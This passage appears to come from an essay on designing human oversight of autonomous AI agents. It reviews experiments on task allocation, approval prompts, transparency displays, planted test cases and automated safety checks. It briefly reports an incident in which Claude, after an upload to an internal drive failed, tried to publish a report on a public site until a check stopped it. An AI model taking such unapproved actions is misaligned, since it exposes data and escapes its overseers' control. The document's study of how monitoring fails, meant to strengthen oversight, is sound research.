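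The researchers measured three kinds of control. Subjective control was how much control participants felt they had, and how content they were afterwards with four randomly chosen decisions. Normative control was the share of decisions that a medical expert judged to follow the ethical guidelines. Moral control was how well the decisions matched the participant's views about which patients should have priority. Each decision scored 1 if it matched those views, −1 if it conflicted with them and 0 if it was unrelated.

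| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Felt control | No significant difference between designs |
| Contentment with decisions | No significant difference |
| Following the guidelines | Best when person and agent divided the patients, then with advice |
| Match with personal values | Close to zero in every design (−0.22 to 0.12) |
| Liking for the task | Lowest when the agent decided everything |
| Moral load | Lowest when the agent decided everything |
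| Surviving patients | Most with advice or divided patients |

Participants liked the task least when the agent decided everything, which agrees with the health professionals' opinions. Their ratings of control did not differ significantly between designs, although Van den Bosch and colleagues write in their abstract that participants could exercise more control in the other two designs. The test statistic corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.10, but the test used only 19 people's ratings, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

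Adherence to the guidelines is the better evidence that sharing gave people more control. But participants and agents followed them in only 54 per cent of decisions overall, because there were too few beds. Some participants did better by looking ahead, for example by sending a severely ill but fit patient to a ward and keeping the intensive care bed for someone who might need it more. The autonomous agent applied its rules to one patient at a time. Its lower score may therefore reflect poor planning, and an agent that planned ahead might have followed the guidelines as well as the shared teams did.

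The measure of moral control apparently failed. The researchers had programmed each participant's values into the agents for the shared and autonomous designs, but the decisions in those designs matched the values no better than chance. The researchers suspect that their abstract questions about age or marital status did not capture what participants cared about.

Participants also rated their moral load, for example whether they had made choices they would have been reluctant to make in real life. They reported the least moral load when the agent decided, but they also liked that design least. People may want to take part even when doing so is unpleasant, perhaps because they would feel worse about leaving such decisions to a machine. Or they may have been bored, since several told the experimenter that they felt less involved.

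Neither triage study included a supervisor who is assigned no decisions but can overrule any of the AI's, so we can't separate the value of having decisions to make from the value of being able to step in.

Mohammad Azhar and Elizabeth Sklar (2017) ran an experiment in which people and robots played a treasure-hunting game together. In one version the person gave the orders and the robot carried them out. In the other, they exchanged reasons and decided together. Azhar and Sklar reported benefits from sharing decisions. The results show that people can do well without complete control, which is a useful correction to the health professionals' first choice. They don't show that people prefer sharing to watching, because the "supervisor" in this study made the decisions rather than watching the robot make them.

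### What people give up to keep control

People's opinions in an interview cost them nothing. Economists have tested the value of control more directly by making people pay for it.

David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler (2014) let people bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately asked how likely they thought each was to succeed. Given those beliefs, participants would have maximised their expected earnings by betting on themselves in 56.4 per cent of cases, but they did so in 64.9 per cent. On average, they were willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of their expected earnings from these bets to keep control. Because the researchers compared choices with each person's own beliefs, overconfidence can't explain the difference.

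Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Cass Sunstein and Tali Sharot (2017) found a similar reluctance to delegate. Their participants often chose for themselves even when letting an adviser choose would have earned them more money, and they seemed to know this.

If a supervisor values control in the same way, the pleasure of deciding helps make up for the effort of stepping in. Suppose the effort and delay of taking over a decision are equivalent to 5 units of harm, and making the decision is worth 8 units to the supervisor. The supervisor would then take over even if they would decide no better than the robot. If this account were right, supervisors would intervene too often, but in the firefighting experiment they left most of the decisions between 4.2 and 5.0 to the robot.

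The difference may lie in how the choice came up. Participants in the betting experiments had to say who would decide, and neither answer took more effort than the other. A firefighting supervisor has to notice a message and interrupt a robot that has already taken charge of the decision, all while other things are happening. The bets also affected participants' own money, whereas a supervisor's decisions affect other people's lives. Someone who would pay to choose their own investments might also pay to avoid choosing which patient gets a bed.

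#### A small say is often enough

People may care more about being able to change a decision than about changing it. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova summarise an experiment with 292 students at ETH Zurich. The students used short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or another person, and they knew the two were equally accurate on average.

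When the students had to accept the estimate as it was, they chose the model over the person 66 per cent of the time. When they could adjust it, they chose the model 7 percentage points more often and were more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and tended to make smaller adjustments when they did.

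This is a poor result for oversight, because large errors are the ones an overseer most needs to catch. But the students had little information, and they had no reason to change an estimate if nothing in the profile suggested it was badly wrong. Sele and Chugunova expect the balance to depend on how reliable the system is and how much the person knows.

Earlier work by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) suggests that people need very little influence over a model to accept it. Their participants made the same kind of prediction and were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could modify its forecasts. They were about as willing when they could change a forecast by at most two percentile points as when they could change it by up to ten. People's approval of an arrangement is therefore weak evidence that it gives them meaningful control.

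### Letting a machine hand out the work

By contrast, some experiments seem to show that people like it when a machine takes charge. In 2015 Matthew Gombolay and colleagues had a participant work with another person and a robot to fetch parts and assemble kits. In one condition the participant assigned all the tasks. In another the participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest. In the third the robot assigned everything.

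The robot assigned tasks significantly better than the participants did, and the participants preferred to give it control. They apparently cared more about working in an efficient team than about who drew up the schedule. This is strong evidence against the idea that people want to make every decision they can.

But the participants were still fetching and building while the robot organised the work. Supervising an autonomous agent is nearly the reverse, because the agent does the work and the person watches it. The decisions were also about who fetched which part, which few people have moral views about. In later experiments, published in 2017, Gombolay and colleagues found that people understood less of what their team was doing when the robot did more of the scheduling. They might have been less happy to give up control if they had needed to take over from the robot.

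Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, studied the kind of handover that dynamic task allocation relies on. They trained an AI model to recognise objects in distorted pictures and pass some pictures on to a person, using a method called learning to defer. They then gave 196 people twenty pictures each.

One group knew that an AI had picked their pictures, and also saw five more that it had kept. A second group got the same kind of pictures but did not know that an AI had picked them. A third group worked on pictures chosen at random.

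| | Selected by AI, and told so | Selected by AI, not told | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

The person and the AI together got about 80 per cent of the pictures right, compared with 76 per cent for the AI alone. The AI would have got only 60 per cent of the delegated pictures right. Judging by these figures, it delegated roughly one picture in six.

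Hemmer and colleagues conclude that delegation raises satisfaction by making people more confident in their ability. The group that did not know about the AI was just as satisfied as the group that did, so people were responding to the pictures rather than to their relationship with the AI. The AI had chosen pictures that people were likely to recognise, and people enjoy doing what they are good at. One of the three satisfaction questions asked how satisfied people were with their performance.

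A firefighting robot that hands over the most morally sensitive decisions would probably not have this effect. Those decisions are hard for everyone, and a supervisor may never find out whether they got one right. The experiment also had no group that only supervised the AI. Still, it gives designers a reason to think about which decisions they pass to people, who may be happier with decisions suited to their skills than with those the AI can't handle.

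Gombolay's and Hemmer's results fit the health professionals' discomfort if people mind being idle or powerless more than they mind taking orders from a machine. If so, a rule that gives supervisors real work could satisfy them even if the agent chooses the work.

### Why watching makes a poor job

Research on work design helps to explain why people dislike watching. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham proposed that five features make a job motivating:

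- variety in the skills it uses
- identity, which means doing a whole piece of work from start to finish
- significance for other people
- autonomy in how to do it
- feedback from the work itself about how well it is going

They combined people's ratings of these features, usually from 1 to 7, into a single score:

motivating potential = ((variety + identity + significance) ÷ 3) × autonomy × feedback.

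Someone who watches an autonomous triage agent without being able to overrule it might rate their job 2 for variety, 3 for identity and 7 for significance, since patients' lives depend on it. Autonomy would be 1, and feedback might be 2 because they rarely learn whether a decision was right. The mean of the first three ratings is 4, so the score is 4 × 1 × 2 = 8, out of a possible 343. If they instead made some of the decisions and could take back others, they might rate the job 4 for variety, 4 for identity, 7 for significance, 5 for autonomy and 4 for feedback, which would raise the score to 5 × 5 × 4 = 100.

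The ratings are invented, and the formula exaggerates the difference. Later researchers found that adding the five ratings predicts job satisfaction about as well as multiplying them. But Stephen Humphrey, Jennifer Nahrgang and Frederick Morgeson combined 259 studies in 2007 and found that people whose jobs had more of the five features, including autonomy, tended to be more satisfied with their work. Most of these studies relied on people's descriptions of their own jobs, so satisfied people may have described theirs more favourably.

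Being able to override the robot gives supervisors more autonomy but little more feedback on their decisions. If a supervisor leaves a decision to the robot and the crew returns safely, the supervisor learns only that nothing went wrong this time. A supervisor who takes the decision back and chooses differently never sees what the robot's choice would have led to. Supervisors can therefore work for months without finding out whether they are good at the job.

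Monitoring can also be more tiring than it looks. In 1979 the sociologist Robert Karasek argued that strain comes from high demands combined with little control over how to meet them. Someone monitoring a system has to stay alert for hours but can't control when anything will happen. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews reviewed the research on vigilance in 2008 and concluded that staying vigilant is stressful and takes hard mental work.

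Not everyone wants a demanding job. Hackman and Oldham expected their five features to matter most to people who strongly wanted to learn and develop. A supervisor on a night shift might prefer a robot that rarely needs attention. The participants in the triage and firefighting studies had volunteered for an experiment lasting minutes or hours, so they may have been unusually keen to have something to do.

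Dynamic task allocation could itself create a poor job if the agent kept all the easy cases. A doctor who normally treats a mixture of patients would get only the ones competing for the last bed, and each decision would mean refusing somebody care. The work would be significant but have little variety, and it would probably be exhausting. People felt a lighter moral load with the autonomous agent, which suggests that they would notice the difference. The second agent in the triage studies also broke the work into fragments, which would reduce task identity and may partly explain why experts lost their overview.

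### What programmers do when checks interrupt them

Programmers who use coding agents choose every day between taking part and letting the agent carry on. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users accepted 97 per cent of Claude Code's approval prompts, which were still the default. It had reported 93 per cent in March. The rise could mean that the agent had improved, that people had become less careful, or that Anthropic had counted differently.

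Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed, and 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed them or told the program to stop prompting them about commands. As of June, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands through. People usually change a default only when they definitely want to, so these users seem to have preferred not taking part at all to taking part in this way.

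If 97 per cent of the commands were fine, a perfectly careful user would approve that many, so the 97 per cent approval rate alone doesn't prove that people approve without thinking. But paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts, which suggests that care doesn't fully explain the rate.

#### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people's habits change with experience. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. A turn is the work the agent does after one message from the user, and the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent rose from about 5 per cent to 9 per cent over a similar range of experience.

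Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check every action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, experienced users have chosen to move from approving actions to supervising, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for taking part.

The rise in interruptions is larger than it may seem, because a typical session has about four turns. If interruptions were independent, a user who interrupted 5 per cent of turns would interrupt at least once in 19 per cent of four-turn sessions, and one who interrupted 9 per cent would do so in 31 per cent.

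The rise has other possible explanations, though. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, which would not count as an interruption. When that user turns the prompts off, they can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so they could interrupt more often while stopping fewer actions in total. The comparison is also between users with different amounts of experience. People who reach 750 sessions presumably like the tool and may have been more confident from the beginning.

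Many interruptions have nothing to do with oversight. A model sorted the reasons in a sample of 500,000. The most common, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical information or make a correction. In 17 per cent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step personally or had changed their mind about the task. These are signs of involvement, but they don't show that users were watching for dangerous actions.

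In another of Anthropic's measurements, interventions by its own employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The employees may have had less to correct. Both this figure and the figures on experience are consistent with people intervening when they see a reason to and having no particular wish to intervene otherwise.

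Since August 2026, newer sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode. Usage figures from after that date will be weaker evidence of what people prefer, because users who never change the setting will give up the prompts by default.

### Do people want every decision or only some?

People are also selective when they supervise coding agents. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for requests to carry out a single action. A plan determines what the agent will build and how, so users have good reason to read it. They also see it only once, before the work begins, whereas they can get dozens of action requests in a session.

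Some of the difference must come from the plans themselves. A user may reject a plan because the AI misunderstood what they wanted, which is a common problem, while most single commands are routine. Rejecting a plan is often just a way to ask for changes. But people would be unlikely to reject more than a third of plans if they had no interest in making these decisions.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each one as the user's or the agent's. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and when the work was finished, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry it out, such as which files to change or which commands to run.

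These figures fit the view that people want to make the decisions they care about and leave the rest to the machine. It explains why Gombolay's participants gave up control of the schedule and why the health professionals wanted to keep decisions about patients. It would also explain the firefighting results, since every decision in that experiment concerned people in a burning building.

The division may have other causes as well. Someone who can't program has to leave the code to the agent. Even an expert has to type a request before the agent does anything, so users make the early decisions. The results show how people work with a coding agent, which may differ from how they would want to work with a better one.

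The decisions people care about aren't always the dangerous ones, which matters for oversight. A programmer may think hard about the design of a web page and pay no attention to the command that deletes the old version from a shared server. Under Anthropic's classification, that command is part of carrying out the plan, and people leave most decisions of that kind to the agent. The moral sensitivity score in the firefighting simulation is at least meant to identify decisions that are both serious and important to the supervisor. If a coding agent prompts the user in the same way for every command, its prompts don't single out such decisions.

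People don't reliably get more involved when the work is harder, either. On Anthropic's service for developers, 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users. Claude Code partly made up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

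Even when people keep the important decisions, the agent can shape what they choose. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference (working out what causes what from data) to analyse a data set with a coding agent and recommend a policy. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The specialists did not know about the coin flips.

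In a study by Herdağdelen and colleagues, participants chose the agent's option on 86 per cent of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the agent had no influence. Afterwards, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any of their answers.

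These specialists took part in the work, and most felt that the result belonged to them. Asking how involved they felt would have given little idea of how much the agent had decided. But following the agent did no obvious harm, because both options were reasonable every time. Someone with no strong view may sensibly accept a good argument for either option, and the trial does not show how many specialists would have resisted a bad argument.

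## What makes useful intervention more likely

People can feel fully involved in a task and still follow the agent on nearly every point, so involvement alone won't make them catch its mistakes. The remedy depends on why they miss them. A supervisor with forty unanswered questions needs fewer decisions to make, while one who has seen only routine messages for an hour may need more.

### Handing over more decisions

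The most direct way to prevent missed interventions is to lower the allocation threshold, as in the cautious firefighting robot. But this works only while the supervisor has time to answer.

Suppose an AI agent faces 100 decisions an hour and a person needs two minutes for each. The person can make at most 30 an hour. A threshold that hands over 70 creates 140 minutes of work every hour. Either 40 decisions go unanswered, or the person spends about 51 seconds on each of the 70, less than half the time they need.

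Even 30 is too many if the person also has to keep an eye on the rest. Let *h* be the number of decisions handed over, and suppose it takes 15 seconds to read the agent's message about each one it keeps. Then

2*h* + 0.25 × (100 − *h*) ≤ 60, so *h* ≤ 20.

Someone who makes 30 decisions an hour has no time to read about the 70 that the agent makes, and will miss any it has misjudged.

Decisions also tend to come in bursts. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly two minutes, queueing theory gives an average wait of *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) minutes before the person can start on one, where *u* is the share of their time the decisions take up. At 15 decisions an hour, the average wait is 1 minute. At 27 an hour, it is 9 minutes, which may be too long for a crew outside a burning building.

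The firefighting experiment stayed within these limits. The cautious robot handed over about nine decisions in at most fifteen minutes, leaving up to 100 seconds for each on average. If the task had moved twice as fast, the same threshold might have led people to rush their decisions.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, created this kind of overload by giving experts 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of mistake the AI was likely to make, or concentrating on borderline grades. The researchers collected opinions and design ideas, so we don't know which approach would catch the most errors.

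Checking only borderline cases would miss the agent's confident errors. A supervisor with time for 20 of the agent's 100 decisions each hour could take the 17 it rates as serious and 3 at random from the other 83. The random checks would have less than a 4 per cent chance of catching any particular error among those 83. But after 100 hours the supervisor would have checked 300 decisions that the agent would otherwise have kept, enough to estimate roughly how often it misjudges them.

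### Showing what a decision depends on

A person with enough time may still lack the information to judge a decision. Firefighting supervisors took back more decisions when they saw the potential consequences, but other experiments suggest that how much this information helps depends on the person's task.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments in which people saw more or less of an agent's reasons, predictions and uncertainty.

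| The person's task | Experiments | Effect of showing more |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the agent's proposals | 6 | Usually better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones, with no change in workload |
| Supervise and step in when needed | 5 | Mostly better performance, often with lower workload |
| Only monitor | 6 | Unclear, partly because few experiments measured performance |

Where the information appears also matters. In two experiments, showing what the automation was doing beside the relevant equipment, or reporting it in spoken messages, helped licensed nuclear operators respond faster and notice more problems. In a third, where an agent ran the whole plant and separate screens showed its activities, the operators noticed fewer problems in the plant and checked less. The extra screens may have drawn their attention away from the plant, although the automation was also more complex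 than before.

Telling people the predicted consequences of an action doesn't always help either. In one experiment, a robot explained that it was turning because of an obstacle, and in a second version it added that this would avoid a collision. The addition did not improve people's awareness of the situation, probably because they could work out the consequence themselves, though the consequences of sending a crew into a fire are less obvious.

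Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, and the reported statistics were too incomplete for van de Merwe and colleagues to calculate an average effect. These limits make it hard to say how much an experienced supervisor would gain.

Explanations can also make people intervene less. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, had 72 people search for victims with a simulated robot. People relied on the robot more when it explained its actions than when it only reported them. There was no evidence that explanations added to their workload. More reliance is useful if the robot is usually right, but it would make people more likely to fail to intervene when the robot is wrong.

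#### Records of an agent's steps

Many software agents show a record of everything they have done, which in principle lets users find any mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested such records in three studies of 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, Microsoft's web-browsing agent.

In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had not found the child price and had estimated it, but only three participants noticed. The record contained the necessary information, but it also contained so much else that people found it tiring to read.

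The researchers then tried three shorter displays. Participants saw an answer and had to decide whether it was correct.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Short explanation with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

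People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this, since searching for a price and multiplying it is a sensible process even if the price is wrong. A checklist directs attention to whether the answer meets the request. But the percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements, and each display came with different tasks, so chance or easier tasks could explain the checklist's lead.

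The third study gives more reason for doubt. Twelve new participants used both the ordinary record and an improved version that linked a checklist and a list of assumptions to the relevant steps. They judged 77 per cent of answers correctly with the improved version and 73 per cent with the ordinary one. The published figures imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each version, and that the improvement came entirely from accepting two more right answers.

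When people caught an error, they did so faster with the new version, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed one, they were more confident than with the old version, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The checklist may have caused this, because it put a green tick beside any requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met. A complete list of what the agent assumed or failed to find would be safer than its own assessment of whether it succeeded.

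### Asking about a plan instead of every action

Reviewing larger pieces of work could reduce both overload and the habit of approving without reading. Suppose a programming task involves 60 commands. Checking each for 20 seconds would take 20 minutes and interrupt the user 60 times, while reading a plan for the whole task might take three minutes and interrupt them once.

Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of single actions. This doesn't prove that people examine plans more carefully, because plans may be faulty more often. Users who caught 75 per cent of both faulty plans and faulty actions, and never rejected a sound one, would produce the same figures if 52 per cent of plans and 4 per cent of actions were faulty.

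A user might reject a plan over the colour of a button but fail to notice that the plan exposes customers' data. To compare reviewing plans with reviewing single actions, researchers would have to put equally serious faults into both and count how many faults people catch in each.

Some dangers arise only after the user has approved a plan. In an incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped Claude and prompted the user to decide what to do next. The user could have read the original plan carefully and found nothing wrong.

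People also change their minds as they see results, and agents make assumptions that nobody thought to discuss beforehand. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price, and only two participants noticed. A sensible compromise would be for people to approve a plan at the start and for the agent to ask again if it departs from the plan or makes an assumption that could change the result.

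Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a gentler version of this in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. Their program, Sidecar, sits beside an agent's chat window and lists decisions the agent has made without asking. Sixteen people used agents with and without it to build a web application and generate a video. With Sidecar, they felt more involved, switched to other activities less, and noticed things they had forgotten to specify. They also reported more mental effort, particularly when its suggestions concerned steps far ahead. Spotting a missing instruction while the agent is still working can keep it from doing the wrong thing, though feeling more involved does not necessarily mean catching more errors.

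### Returning people to manual work

Someone who has stopped checking because the machine always seems to work may need to do the job themselves for a while, since a better display or question will not help them.

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested temporarily giving a task back to people, using a flight simulation similar to the one that had revealed complacency. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine gauges from the computer for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. Others left the gauges to the computer throughout.

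Participants detected few of the computer's failures during the first 40 minutes of automation. The two groups that then did ten minutes of manual work detected significantly more afterwards. The experiment doesn't show whether they improved because they had practised with the gauges, had a change from monitoring, or remembered that faults occurred. It also ended within 40 minutes of the manual period, so the benefit might fade over a longer shift.

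A supervisor who took over the firefighting robot's work manually would have to make routine decisions as well as serious ones, which can take a lot of time. If 100 decisions arise in an hour, about 17 arise in ten minutes, and making all 17 would take 33 minutes. The supervisor could take over only one kind of decision, such as whether to put out small fires, or do the manual work in a quiet period.

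*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a wider review, supports changing the division of work, though not short manual periods specifically. It combined 35 studies of automation whose role changed during the task. With changing automation, people did better by about 0.30 standard deviations on measures related to safety, such as noticing critical events and recovering from failures. Someone in the middle of that group would do better than about 62 per cent of the comparison group. But the comparisons included purely manual work as well as fixed automation, so we can't tell from the average how much a fixed system would gain from occasional manual control.

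Johnson found that the benefits were smallest and least consistent when a drop in the person's performance triggered the change in task allocation. This seems to conflict with the flight simulation, where giving poor monitors ten minutes of manual work helped. The results may differ because of who received the work. Johnson describes operators who worried that the machine would take over as soon as they made a mistake, whereas the poor monitors in the simulation were given more to do.

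Manual periods could also help to preserve skills, but only two of the studies tested people's manual performance afterwards. One found no difference between changing and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after changing automation. A pilot or commander may need far more than ten minutes of practice to stay competent.

### Planting test cases

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so X-ray systems sometimes add a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if they suspect something, and learns at once whether the threat was artificial. This gives screeners more threats to find and feedback they would hardly ever get from real ones (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Under EU rules, screeners who miss too many of the artificial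 threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

Signal detection theory suggests that planting errors could help a supervisor of an AI agent catch more errors. In the earlier example, where 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, the supervisor's best cut-off catches only 38 per cent of errors. If the organisation plants errors in another 3 per cent of decisions, and the supervisor treats these as seriously as real ones, the best cut-off catches about 74 per cent.

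In 1,000 decisions with ten real errors, the supervisor would catch about seven errors instead of four, but needless interventions would rise from about 34 to 184. The extra catches are worth this only if a miss is more than about 40 times as bad as a needless intervention. Planting errors makes most sense when misses are very harmful, or when people have become more reluctant to step in than the risk justifies.

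#### How many test cases are enough?

Planted errors can also be used to measure how many errors people catch, which is hard to measure in real work because nobody knows about all the errors. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They calculated how many planted images a screener had to see in six months to get a reliable score. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck.

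| Reliability | Suitable use | Planted images per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Comparing groups, or a first impression of a person | 93–189 |
| 0.8 | Decisions that affect the person, such as retraining | 159–324 |
| 0.9 | The same, with greater certainty | 357–728 |

The required number rose over the years as the average hit rate climbed above 90 per cent, because it is difficult to rank people who find nearly everything. Longer tests help in a predictable way. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has a reliability of

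*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Doubling a test with a reliability of 0.7 therefore raises it to 1.4 ÷ 1.7 = 0.82.

An organisation that only wants to know how well its supervisors do as a group can pool their results. If they catch 80 per cent of 100 planted errors, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. With 250 planted errors, it is about 5 points.

Collecting these numbers is easy for some agents and nearly impossible for others. If 2 per cent of decisions are planted, 100 test cases require 5,000 decisions. An agent that makes 100 decisions an hour reaches that number in 50 hours, but a firefighting robot that makes thirteen decisions per building would need almost 400 fires. A fire service should not plant false rescue decisions in real fires anyway, so it would have to run the tests in simulations. Approval prompts are easier to test, because an organisation can change the text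 of a prompt without changing the command that runs.

#### Can people tell that it is a test?

Test cases are useful only if people treat them like real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images, and judged from the ratings that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for threats the system had added to loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for those it had added to a bag. Screeners might learn to look for signs of a fake and overlook a real weapon.

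Even so, screeners who did better on planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry actual prohibited items through security. Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of 1,184 such tests, in which screeners found 79 per cent of the items. A score one standard deviation higher went with odds of finding an item that were about 1.5 times as high. For a typical screener, that would mean a chance of about 85 per cent instead of 79. Hit rates were higher on planted images than in covert tests, so a score of 90 per cent doesn't mean that a screener would find 90 per cent of real threats.

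The airport data lack a proper count of false alarms, because many of the ordinary bags that screeners were recorded as rejecting broke other rules, such as those on liquids. Planting cases that are known to be safe would solve this. Suppose two supervisors each catch 60 per cent of planted errors, but one intervenes in 1 per cent of the safe cases and the other in 30 per cent. Their sensitivities are about 2.6 and 0.8. The first supervisor can tell good decisions from bad ones and should probably step in more readily. The second needs better information or training, and encouraging them to step in more would mostly produce more false alarms.

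#### Testing oversight for regulators

Planted cases could also show whether oversight satisfies the law. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether oversight meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist, asking for instance whether there is a stop button and whether overseers know about automation bias. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect and correct bad outputs.

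A checklist takes few resources but doesn't measure how many errors overseers catch. Experiments can measure this, but they need specialists, and the results may not carry over to another workplace or a new version of the system. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. A small test with planted errors for every high-risk system would be a better safeguard, at least where people can agree on what counts as an error, which is much harder for fairness than for a misread X-ray.

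There is some time to develop such tests. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the oversight duties for uses such as recruitment until 2 December 2027. Until then, contracts will mostly determine whether anyone checks that human oversight works. A hospital or bank could already require its supplier to report hit and false alarm rates from planted cases.

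### Letting an automated check go first

If people catch few dangerous actions among many harmless ones, a machine can screen the actions first. People then have fewer decisions to make, and a larger share of those decisions need their attention.

Suppose a coding agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. At the error rates Anthropic measured in early tests, its two-stage check would block 83 of the dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would make about 483 decisions instead of 100,000, and about one in six of those actions would be dangerous instead of one in a thousand.

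The other 17 dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone looking at them. But people asked to approve each action may do worse. At the 13.6 per cent rate of Anthropic's paid testers, they would stop about 14 of the 100 dangerous actions and let 86 through.

#### What the flagged sessions show

In the real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested was more common with manual approval (6.3 per cent) than with the automated check (2.4 per cent). Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting records from a live database. The gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

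The sessions came from ordinary work at a time when the automated check was optional, so users chose their own group rather than being assigned at random. Users may have kept manual approval because they were changing important systems, where mistakes do more harm. Or those who chose the automated check may have been more skilled and given clearer instructions.

The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 63 harmful manual sessions and 63 harmful automated ones. If Anthropic's systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones, the rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. To rule this out, we would need to know how many sessions of each kind there were and how Anthropic's systems chose which to flag.

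A fairer test would randomly assign new users either the automated check or manual approval as their default, then compare all the harm in each group, including users who later switched. Anthropic's decision to change the default for some plans before others might allow a rougher version of this test, since many users will have changed modes without choosing to.

#### What is left for the person

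A person still has to say what they want the agent to do, because no check can work that out from vague instructions. They also decide what happens when the agent asks for permission after a block, or when repeated blocks return the session to manual approval. These occasions need not be common; at Gusto, a payroll company that uses the automated check, about 10 per cent of sessions included a block.

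When the agent does ask, the person should have a real choice. In the drone experiment, people with only one available action felt less responsible for what happened. A message that only lets the person confirm the block would have the same drawback, so the agent should explain what it was trying to do, why the check stopped it, and what else it could try.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Someone who has left approvals to the check for months will have had little recent practice at this, and may assume that it would already have blocked anything dangerous. These reviews are a good place to plant test cases, even if there are too few of them to assess each reviewer's performance.
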